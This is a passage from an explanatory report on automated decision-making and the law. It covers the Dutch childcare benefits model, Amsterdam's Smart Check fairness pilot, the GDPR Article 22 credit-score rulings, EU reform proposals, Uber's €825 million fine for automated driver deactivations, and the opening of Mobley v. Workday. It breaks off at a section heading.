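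The model mainly determined who ran the risk, and it placed more of that risk on foreigners and the poor. This was wrong in itself, regardless of how many families were ruined. Officials also used the scores where they should not have. In its 2022 letter, the ministry admitted that officials had attached them to files in investigations of organised fraud, which it had denied to parliament in December 2021, and had used them in an inquiry into terrorist financing.

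### Compensation so far

By March 2026 about 69,000 people had applied for compensation, and the state had recognised just over 43,000 as victims, according to *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) on the government's website, Rijksoverheid. Victims had received a little over €40,000 on average. According to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), each gets at least €30,000 on top of cancelled debts, and about 7,400 people had objected to the result of their assessment.

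Parents who lost more, such as a house or a job, can claim for further damage. About 19,000 had done so by March, and 3,300 had been paid. The government wants everyone entitled to this extra money to have an offer by the end of 2027. In September the foundation that handles most of these claims was completing about 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The budget for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* (2026).

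The state may also have compensated many people who were not victims. The newspaper NRC, drawing on seven sources and internal emails and memos, found at least 20,000 such recipients, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If that is right, nearly half the official count is wrong, and any estimate of the model's share based on that count is less certain. Meanwhile, the group of people with a claim is growing. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to Drimble's *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* (2026). Eight days later, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling on behalf of three parties in parliament.

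### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

The benefits service permanently stopped using the model in 2020, but it says it still needs a way to choose which claims to check, because nobody can check them all by hand. The city of Amsterdam had the same problem with welfare applications and tried to solve it with a model called Smart Check. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and published the results in 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city handed over its code and documents and ran the reporters' tests on its confidential data. The reporters never saw individual records, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own figures.

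Smart Check estimated whether an application was "investigation-worthy" from 15 features of the applicant's behaviour and circumstances. They excluded gender, nationality and ethnic background, though the designers knew that some features could act as proxies for these. The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose workings people can inspect. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real problems among them.

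The training data came from past investigations and had two weaknesses. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was partly a subjective judgement, and more than half the training cases had that label, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people on welfare.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality.

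To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants are labelled "investigation-worthy". If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have 50 such cases. Unproblematic applications get the opposite weights, 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western applicants, so both groups have 50 of those too. The model can then no longer learn that non-Western applicants are riskier overall. Amsterdam weighted its data in the same directions, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but a gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

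From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreigners, and women 22 per cent more often than men. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. The city gave up the project in late November 2023.

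Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, because far fewer real applicants had problems than the training data suggested. Raising the threshold would have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting had balanced the model's errors on one set of applicants, but the balance did not hold for the next set.

Some critics objected to the project itself. MIT Technology Review reported that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, was alarmed that an algorithm would assess every welfare applicant for potential fraud. Adjusting error rates between groups would not answer that objection.

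### Why fairness measures conflict

Even a model that performed in use exactly as it had in testing would have faced a mathematical difficulty. For any group of applicants, let

- *p*, the base rate, be the share who really have a problem with their application;
- TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of those people whom the model flags;
- PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who really have a problem;
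- FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of people without a problem whom the model flags anyway.

In a group of *N* people, the model correctly flags TPR × *p* × *N*. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people without a problem gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

In this example, a model seems fair to two groups of 1,000 that differ only in their base rates. It finds 60 per cent of the problems in each group (TPR = 0.6), and half its flags in each group are correct (PPV = 0.5).

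| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a problem | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Correctly flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 60 |
| People without a problem | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |

Flagged people in both groups are equally likely to have made an error, but an innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in the other group. She does not deserve this extra risk, which comes from other people's errors.

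Amsterdam's first model produced a similar conflict. Among flagged applicants, 39.6 per cent of the Dutch and 33.3 per cent of the non-Dutch had no problem, so the Dutch fared worse by that measure. But among all applicants without a problem, the model flagged 25.9 per cent of the Dutch and 43.9 per cent of the non-Dutch. The city chose to measure wrong flags as a share of everyone in each group, which gave 13.7 per cent for the Dutch and 17.7 per cent for the non-Dutch. Equalising that measure would not quite equalise the risk to innocent people. If the model wrongly flagged 60 people in each group in the table, it would flag 7.5 per cent of the innocent people in group A and 6.7 per cent of those in group B.

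Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. That is slightly too strong. The formula rules out equal values of PPV, TPR and FPR together, unless the base rates are equal or the model makes no false accusations (or finds no problems at all). A city can still choose which of the three to give up:

- It can accept the unequal false positive rates.
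- It can wrongly flag more people in group B, 135 instead of 60, until the rate there is also 15 per cent. Only 31 per cent of flags in group B would then be right, and nobody in group A would be better off.
- It can flag fewer people in group A until the rate there falls to 6.7 per cent. With half the flags still right, the model would find about 53 of the 200 problems instead of 120.

The third option protects innocent people but misses some errors. It also applies a stricter standard of suspicion to one group than to the other, which may be unlawful if nationality defines the groups. The choice also depends on *p*, which the city knows only from its investigators' judgements. If they were too quick to find fault with foreigners, part of the difference in base rates comes from bias.

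Better evidence would reduce wrong flags in every group. A city can also reduce the harm a wrong flag does, for instance by sending a polite question before it demands bank statements. A military has much less room to limit the harm when software marks people as targets in a war.

### Whether people choose better

The main defence of these models is that caseworkers are biased too, and nobody measures their bias. The City of Amsterdam made this case in the Dutch government's algorithm register. It stated that Smart Check treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it could pick out applications worth investigating better than staff could.

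Lighthouse Reports' figures support only part of this. Caseworkers were biased against women, whom they wrongly investigated more often than men. But they appeared to wrongly investigate foreigners less often than Dutch citizens, so the first model was worse for foreigners than the caseworkers it would replace. After reweighting, the model looked fairer than the caseworkers in tests on past applications. The live pilot did not support the claim that the model was better at finding problems.

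The childcare scandal provides stronger evidence against human selection. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that officials looking for organised fraud had searched the records by nationality on their own initiative, without a model. In two investigations they requested data on every applicant of a particular nationality. The authority ruled this discriminatory too. The searches were cruder than the model, which used dozens of facts about each person and whose only nationality input was whether they were Dutch.

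No one knows whether Smart Check was fairer than Amsterdam's caseworkers in live use, because the model replaced them completely during the pilot, leaving no caseworker decisions to compare with its own. The city could have found out by continuing to send a random share of applications to caseworkers.

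## Credit scores and the European right to an explanation

A credit score predicts how likely someone is to pay what they owe. Agencies calculate these scores and sell them to banks and phone companies, so the company that turns a customer away may not know how the agency calculated the score. The EU's highest court has ruled in two disputes over credit scores. It interpreted the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, to determine when a machine has made a decision and what explanation the person can demand.

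### The ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Although the article is worded as a right, the Court of Justice treats it as a general ban, so an organisation can break it even if the people affected never complain or never find out that the decision was automated.

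An organisation may still automate a decision fully in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The Court expects any law that authorises automated decisions to grant the same rights, and to require sound statistical methods and measures against error and discrimination. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or religion. These rights allow human intervention to come after the decision. If a loan applicant has consented, a bank can refuse her automatically, and an employee need only look at the case if she asks.

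Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's overview, connects the ban with human dignity, arguing that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision. The Court puts more weight on the risks of error and discrimination. The exceptions to the ban fit the Court's reason better, because if it were wrong in itself for a machine to judge a person, a phone company's need to process contracts would hardly justify it.

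Other articles of the GDPR require organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions when collecting their data, and again whenever someone asks. Organisations must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. A right to an explanation of the individual decision appears only in the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. Companies could therefore argue that they only had to give people a general description.

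### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a private German agency, scores people by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and assuming they will behave alike. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the decisions.

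The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw that if SCHUFA was right, she could not get a useful explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would owe her none because it had only supplied a score. The lender might owe her one but could not say how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Companies could then avoid most of Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another issue the refusal.

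The Court of Justice of the EU closed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court read "decision" broadly, to cover any act with a significant effect on the person. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automatic. On its effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

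SCHUFA therefore needs an exception of its own and must give people the information directly. The judges left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided such an exception. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies calculate them.

Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic law blog, observed that the case met the other conditions more clearly than the requirement that the score be a decision, and that the judges had relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of what banks do. A fair objection to treating the score as a decision is that the agency's legal duties then depend on how other companies behave, since the lender sets the cut-off and the agency may not know how rigidly each client applies it. But an agency can ask its clients how they use the score, while a refused applicant cannot find out.

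The ruling's reach is less clear. The hiring tool in the ICO's case study resembles SCHUFA's score, since a red mark nearly always led to rejection. The Dutch childcare model is a harder case because officials decided each claim without seeing the score. A court could reasonably conclude that they did not draw strongly on it, even though being selected exposed a parent to ruin.

### What an explanation has to contain

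In the second case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency went to court, claiming that the logic was a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found this explanation insufficient, but the agency supplied nothing more and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment.

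CK then asked Vienna's administrative court to enforce it. An expert appointed by the court thought the agency should give her the data it held on her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert thought it should also supply a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The court had reason to want a check because the information CK had received showed very good credit, yet the operator had refused her as a bad risk.

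In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The "meaningful information" they receive must help them understand the reasons for a decision, because they need to understand those reasons to contest it. Even when the calculation is complicated, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person understands which of their data it used and how.

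Handing over the algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not make sense of either. The company does not have to disclose the full algorithm if it can explain the decision more simply. For credit scores, the judges suggested that one way to do this is to tell the person how far the result would have changed with different data.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The judges held that EU law rules this out, because the authority or court has to weigh each case separately.

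This gives CK less than the expert wanted. She has no general right to the formula or to other people's scores, so she may be unable to tell for herself whether an explanation is true. The judges said that if the Vienna court confirmed that the agency had given her and the operator different scores, the agency would have to explain the difference. But someone given a false but plausible explanation may never think to complain. The dispute was over €10 a month, and CK waited more than five years for this ruling after winning in the federal court.

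### One refusal explained three ways

Suppose Lena applies for a similar phone contract. The agency gives her a score based on her years at her current address up to a maximum of five (*y*), her monthly income in euros (*m*) and the number of unpaid debts on her record (*d*):

score = 50 + 4*y* + 0.01*m* − 25*d*

The operator accepts customers who score at least 60. Lena has lived at her address for one year and earns €1,800 a month. Her record shows one unpaid debt, which belongs to the previous tenant. She scores 50 + 4 + 18 − 25 = 47, so the operator refuses her.

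If the agency sends her only the formula above, without defining the letters, she can do nothing with it. If it also defines the letters and gives her the values, she has everything she needs, provided she is comfortable with algebra. But a real model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways nobody could work through by hand.

The agency gives her a list of the factors it considered, which were her income, her time at her address and her payment history. The list is easy to read, but she cannot tell from it which factor counted against her. She might guess it was her income and send in her payslips, which would change nothing because the agency already has the right figure.

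**What would have changed the result.** The agency tells her which single changes would have been enough:

| Change in her record | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No unpaid debt instead of one | 72 | Accepted |
| Five years at her address instead of one | 63 | Accepted |
| Income of €3,100 instead of €1,800 | 60 | Accepted |

Lena sees at once that the agency has recorded a debt she never had. She can ask for the creditor's name, show that the debt is not hers and have the score recalculated. The third explanation is the only one that lets an ordinary customer both find the mistake and know that correcting it will be enough. It also reveals less of the agency's method than the formula would, especially if the agency leaves out the scores.

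Even this explanation can mislead if the company chooses which changes to mention. "You would have been accepted with an income of €3,100" is true, but it leaves out the false debt. The agency should also give her the data it holds about her, which the GDPR already entitles her to see.

An individual explanation is more useful for correcting a wrong fact than for showing that a rule is unfair. A short time at an address, for example, can be a proxy for having recently arrived in the country. Lena would learn that she lost points for having lived at her address for only one year, but not whether reliable payers who are migrants are refused more often under this rule than other reliable payers. Someone would have to compare results across many applicants to show that, as the reporters did in Amsterdam.

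### Looser rules in Britain and perhaps in the EU

Britain has relaxed its version of the ban. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* describes the old rule, under which organisations could automate significant decisions only within similar exceptions. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The strict limits now mainly cover decisions that use sensitive data. For other decisions, a lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract or get the applicant's explicit consent. It must tell her about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British courts may consider the two EU rulings but do not have to follow them, because both came after Brexit.

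The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the reasoning. Article 22 would set out when automated decisions "are allowed", and a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. At present, on a strict reading of "necessary", a bank that could employ a clerk to assess loans cannot use this exception.

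The Council, which represents the member states' governments, has moved back towards the existing text. Its first draft appeared to drop the change to Article 22 altogether, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the presidency proposed a compromise, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), that would keep Article 22 as a ban with limited exceptions and put the point about contracts in the preamble. A June draft kept that point in the preamble. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. In late November talks were still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its own, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

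The case for loosening the rule rests partly on legal certainty, the Commission's stated reason, and partly on practical grounds. A bank can nearly always hire a clerk to make the decision, so on the strict reading the contract exception almost never applies, and banks are pushed towards asking for consent. Consent protects an applicant very little if she cannot get a loan without it. Bank staff might also do more good by carefully examining contested refusals than by routinely signing off every decision. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that the Council is trimming the legal changes, expanding the preamble and leaving more to regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. That complaint is about the whole package, but it also fits the treatment of Article 22.

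Opponents want to keep the general ban. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warns that the Commission's plan would make automated decisions easier at the expense of the people affected. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objects to moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Their case is strongest where people are unlikely to complain. Rights to respond and contest help only those who notice a decision and have the time and confidence to fight it, as many Robodebt recipients did not. If automation becomes the normal method, people will have to rely mostly on these rights, which apply only after the decision, for protection.

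Another part of the package could weaken the right to an explanation more directly. People usually get the explanation by requesting access to their data, and the Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests made "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company could try to use this against Lena, who mainly wants a phone. The Council's version is narrower. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that a company would have to demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example where someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. But the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the June draft, also counts requests intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" as abusive. Companies might try to invoke this against people gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

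The outcome in Parliament is uncertain. Citing noyb, a privacy group that opposes the reform, The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that most of the centre-right tends to favour looser digital rules. The centre-left has defended the current rules, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals.

### The AI Act's duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act places duties on the organisations that build and use "high-risk" systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Builders must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias in themselves, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary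 training and authority.

These duties apply whether the machine decides or only recommends, so a company cannot escape them by having a person sign off on the decision. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision about them, even if a human made the decision. In other respects it is narrower than the GDPR. It exempts systems used only for military purposes, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A European system like Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

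The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026. CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* reports that the Commission suggested a delay of up to 16 months because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. Parliament and the Council agreed on a new timetable in May, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the change became law in the summer. The oversight duty will now apply to credit scoring and hiring from December 2027. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess what counts as effective oversight, but the delay means that people refused credit or a job before then cannot rely on that duty.

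## Uber's automatic deactivation of drivers

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 because the company's software had locked drivers out of their accounts without human review. The fine is the second largest under the GDPR and the largest for breaking the ban on solely automated decisions in Article 22. Uber's drivers get their customers through its app, so a permanent block has the effect of a dismissal, even for drivers who are formally self-employed. Uber has appealed.

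### From a French complaint to a Dutch fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered automated decisions to disconnect drivers, transfers of their data out of the EU, and what Uber told them about that data. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority took the lead. It began investigating in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*.

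The same complaint had already led to two fines, both of which Uber is contesting. The first, of €10 million, was for poor transparency. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), Uber's faults included offering drivers its guidance notes only in English. The second, of €290 million in 2024, was for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection. The ruling on deactivations took longest, coming about eight years after the earliest events it covers.

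### What the software did

Uber's software tracked how drivers behaved on the road and how customers rated them, and temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two of the triggers: the system concluded that a driver had taken an unnecessary detour to raise the fare, or had accepted a trip without intending to complete it. Both conclusions are guesses about the driver's motive. For example, a location trace can show that a route was long, but the driver may have been avoiding roadworks or doing what the passenger asked.

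Low customer ratings also led to a temporary block, and persistently low ratings to a permanent one. According to the authority's statement, which Paganini (2026) quotes at length in *When the Algorithm Fires You*, all this happened between 2018 and 2022 and no human assessed the cases. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* says the conduct began in 2020, but the authority's own dates are more reliable. The authority did not say how many drivers the software had blocked in total.

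### Why the authority found two breaches

The first breach was of the ban on solely automated decisions. The authority found no human involvement, which makes this case simpler than SCHUFA's, where a bank received the score and issued the refusal. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *Une Nouvelle Sanction De La Société UBER*, the authority added that human review counts only if it is effective and can change the outcome.

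The effect on drivers was significant enough for Article 22 because they could not take rides while blocked. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) quotes a statement by Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair: "From one moment to the next, they no longer had any income through Uber." The authority applied this reasoning to both temporary and permanent blocks.

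Uber has a contract with every driver, so it might have tried to use the exception for automated decisions that are necessary to a contract. But it now says that people review these decisions, which makes it hard to argue that full automation was ever necessary. The European Commission's proposed change to Article 22 would remove that difficulty, and PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes that the analysis would have been different under that change. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) warns that Uber's process might not have been legal even under Britain's looser rules, which still require safeguards.

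The second breach was that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) identifies the rules as Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, which cover data that a company collects from a person and data it gets from others, such as customers' ratings. The duty to disclose applies even when a company may lawfully automate a decision, and meeting it does not make a prohibited decision lawful.

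The second breach made the first harder to discover. A driver cannot tell from a message that an account is blocked that no person made the decision, and a driver who assumes that a manager has reviewed the evidence has less reason to demand a human review. In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, PPC Land reports.

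### Uber's reply

Uber disputes both the finding and the size of the fine. It told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation for any reason. *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) carries a statement in which Uber said that the authority had examined policies "discontinued years ago" and that the company now has human reviews, safeguards and a right of appeal. Uber calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says that in 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings.

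The two sides therefore disagree about whether a person took part in the permanent deactivations, and Uber's records from the time should help to settle this. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported the company as saying that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. But the phrase comes from a newspaper's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence.

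The figure of 126 helps Uber less than it seems to, because it covers only one year, during the pandemic, and counts only permanent removals for low ratings. It leaves out drivers whom the software blocked temporarily, and Uber does not dispute that those blocks were automatic. But if Uber removed about as many drivers in each of the five years, or 630 in all, the fine would come to about €1.3 million per driver, far more than any of them is likely to have lost.

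GDPR fines are meant to deter rather than compensate, and the maximum rises with the size of the company, to 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum fine was €1.78 billion, and the authority imposed a little under half of that. Drivers receive none of the money, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

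### When human approval is only symbolic

If Uber proves that employees approved the permanent deactivations, the appeal may depend on whether their approval was more than a formality. Courts in Amsterdam had already considered that question in cases that drivers from Britain and Portugal brought against Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company.

Uber had accused several of these drivers of fraud and closed their accounts. It told the district court that specialists at its Kraków office had investigated each case. In March 2021 the court accepted this and held that the decisions were not solely automated. The court also thought that the automatic block at the start of an investigation had too little lasting effect to fall under Article 22.

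The following month the same court published a judgment with the opposite result. It ordered Uber to reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver because the company had dismissed them by automated processing alone (Butler, 2021, *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process*). The drivers said that Uber's technology had supplied mistaken information and that the company had given them no proper evidence of fraud. The judgment carries little weight as a precedent because Uber did not appear in court, so the judges heard only the drivers' side.

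On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found largely for the drivers in their appeal against the March ruling. It accepted that Uber's staff had played some part in the deactivations but considered that part little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the staff in Kraków had, and the drivers had had no chance to put their case to those staff.

The judges were applying a test from European data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22, which require human oversight to be more than token. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The appeal ruling made this test much harder to pass with a merely formal review, because the company had to prove that its reviewers met the standard. That seems fair, since a dismissed driver cannot find out who looked at the file or for how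 long. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority goes further in its 2025 draft guidance and expects reviewers to use their power to overrule the machine when a case warrants it.

Ola's case concerned decisions short of dismissal. In 2021 the district court found that Ola's software deducted money from drivers' earnings without human involvement. The Court of Appeal also treated the calculation of drivers' "fraud probability scores" as automated decision-making, although a score does not dismiss anyone by itself, and ordered Ola to explain the calculation. The EU's highest court took much the same view of SCHUFA's scores eight months later. Both Ola and Uber had invoked trade secrets, but the judges did not consider this a good reason to deny drivers an explanation. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully with the ruling.

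When it imposed the 2026 fine, the authority departed from the district court's view that temporary blocks matter too little to count. The authority has the better argument. A full-time driver who is mistakenly blocked for a week loses about a quarter of that month's income, and being cleared of wrongdoing afterwards does not help her pay her rent.

### Ratings as a source of bias

Uber's customers rate its drivers, and some customers may be prejudiced. The authority fined Uber for leaving out human assessment, not for discrimination, and there is no public evidence that Uber's minority drivers in Europe lost their accounts more often than other drivers. The suspicion that they did rests on a general argument and on research into other platforms.

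In many countries, an employer who dismissed a driver because passengers disliked his race would break the law. *Discriminating Tastes* (Rosenblat, Levy and colleagues, 2017) argues that if the company instead removes every driver below a certain rating, the same passengers can get him dismissed by rating him poorly, and nobody has to state the reason.

Prejudice from a small share of passengers could be enough to get a driver deactivated. Suppose a platform removes drivers whose average rating falls below 4.6 stars, and a driver would average 4.7 if every passenger rated him fairly. If one passenger in 20 gives him one star instead of five because of his accent, his average falls by 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, to 4.5, and he loses his account.

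Researchers have found similar gaps elsewhere. Hannák and colleagues reported in 2017 that workers' ratings on TaskRabbit and Fiverr, two marketplaces for freelance work, were correlated with their race and gender, though the work itself may have differed. Botelho and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) found stronger evidence on a home-services platform that replaced its five-star scale with a thumbs up or down. Customers rated non-white workers slightly lower than white ones under the old scale, and the gap disappeared after the change. The quality of the work is unlikely to have changed at the same time, so the five-star scale had probably let customers express a mild bias. It is still unknown whether this happens with taxi rides in Paris or Amsterdam.

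Even a careful reviewer might not notice ethnic bias in a driver's ratings. In the example, the driver's file contains a low average and some one-star ratings without comments, which an honest employee could take as signs of bad service. To detect the bias, Uber would have to compare ratings across many drivers, which is difficult if it does not record their ethnicity.

### What a genuine review would have required

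To assess a driver suspected of padding a fare, the reviewer would have needed the route, the traffic at the time and any messages with the passenger, and would have had to ask the driver for an explanation before the block began. Uber could have withheld the disputed part of the fare and left the account open during the review, even though it could fairly object that fraud continues in the meantime. An immediate block is easier to defend when a passenger may be in danger, but neither mechanism in this case concerned passenger safety.

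There was even less reason to hurry over low ratings, because they build up over many trips. A reviewer could have read the individual ratings and comments, discounted complaints about things outside the driver's control, such as traffic or the price, heard the driver's side and decided to keep him on. Uber could probably have afforded this. By its own figure, there were 126 drivers to review, which at half a working day each would have taken about 500 hours, or roughly three months' work for one employee. Reviewing every temporary block would have cost more, but nobody outside Uber can estimate how much without knowing how many there were.

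The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and requires the platform to give written reasons. Courts will probably still have to ask, as the Amsterdam judges did, what the person making the decision knew and whether the driver had a hearing, because an employee who confirms the software's choice in a few seconds might seem to meet the first requirement.

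## Workday and the question of who rejected the applicant

Uber used its own software on its own drivers, but when an employer rents screening software from a supplier, each company can say the other was responsible for a rejection. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which a rejected job applicant brought in a US federal court in California in February 2023. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software for personnel management and other tasks. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far decide only which claims can go ahead and who may join them.

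### More than a hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and experience in finance, IT support and customer service. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) summarises his allegation that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. He also alleges that one job had much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for the same company, and that another time he applied at 12.55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1.50 a.m.

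Mobley claims that the tools put Black, older and disabled applicants at a disadvantage. He relies on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice that harms a protected group more than others can be unlawful even if nobody intended that result. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, President Trump issued an order in 2025 against use of the theory by the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Private lawsuits like this one therefore matter more now.

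A hundred rejections in a row are weaker evidence than they seem. If an applicant has a 10 per cent chance of passing each first screening, and the results are independent, the chance of failing all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If the chance of passing is 3 per cent, it is about 1 in 21. The rejection at 1.50 a.m. suggests that no person read the application, but a simple filter set by the employer would have been just as fast. Judge Rita Lin let the claim proceed because at this stage a court assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they make the claim plausible.

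### The supplier as the employer's agent

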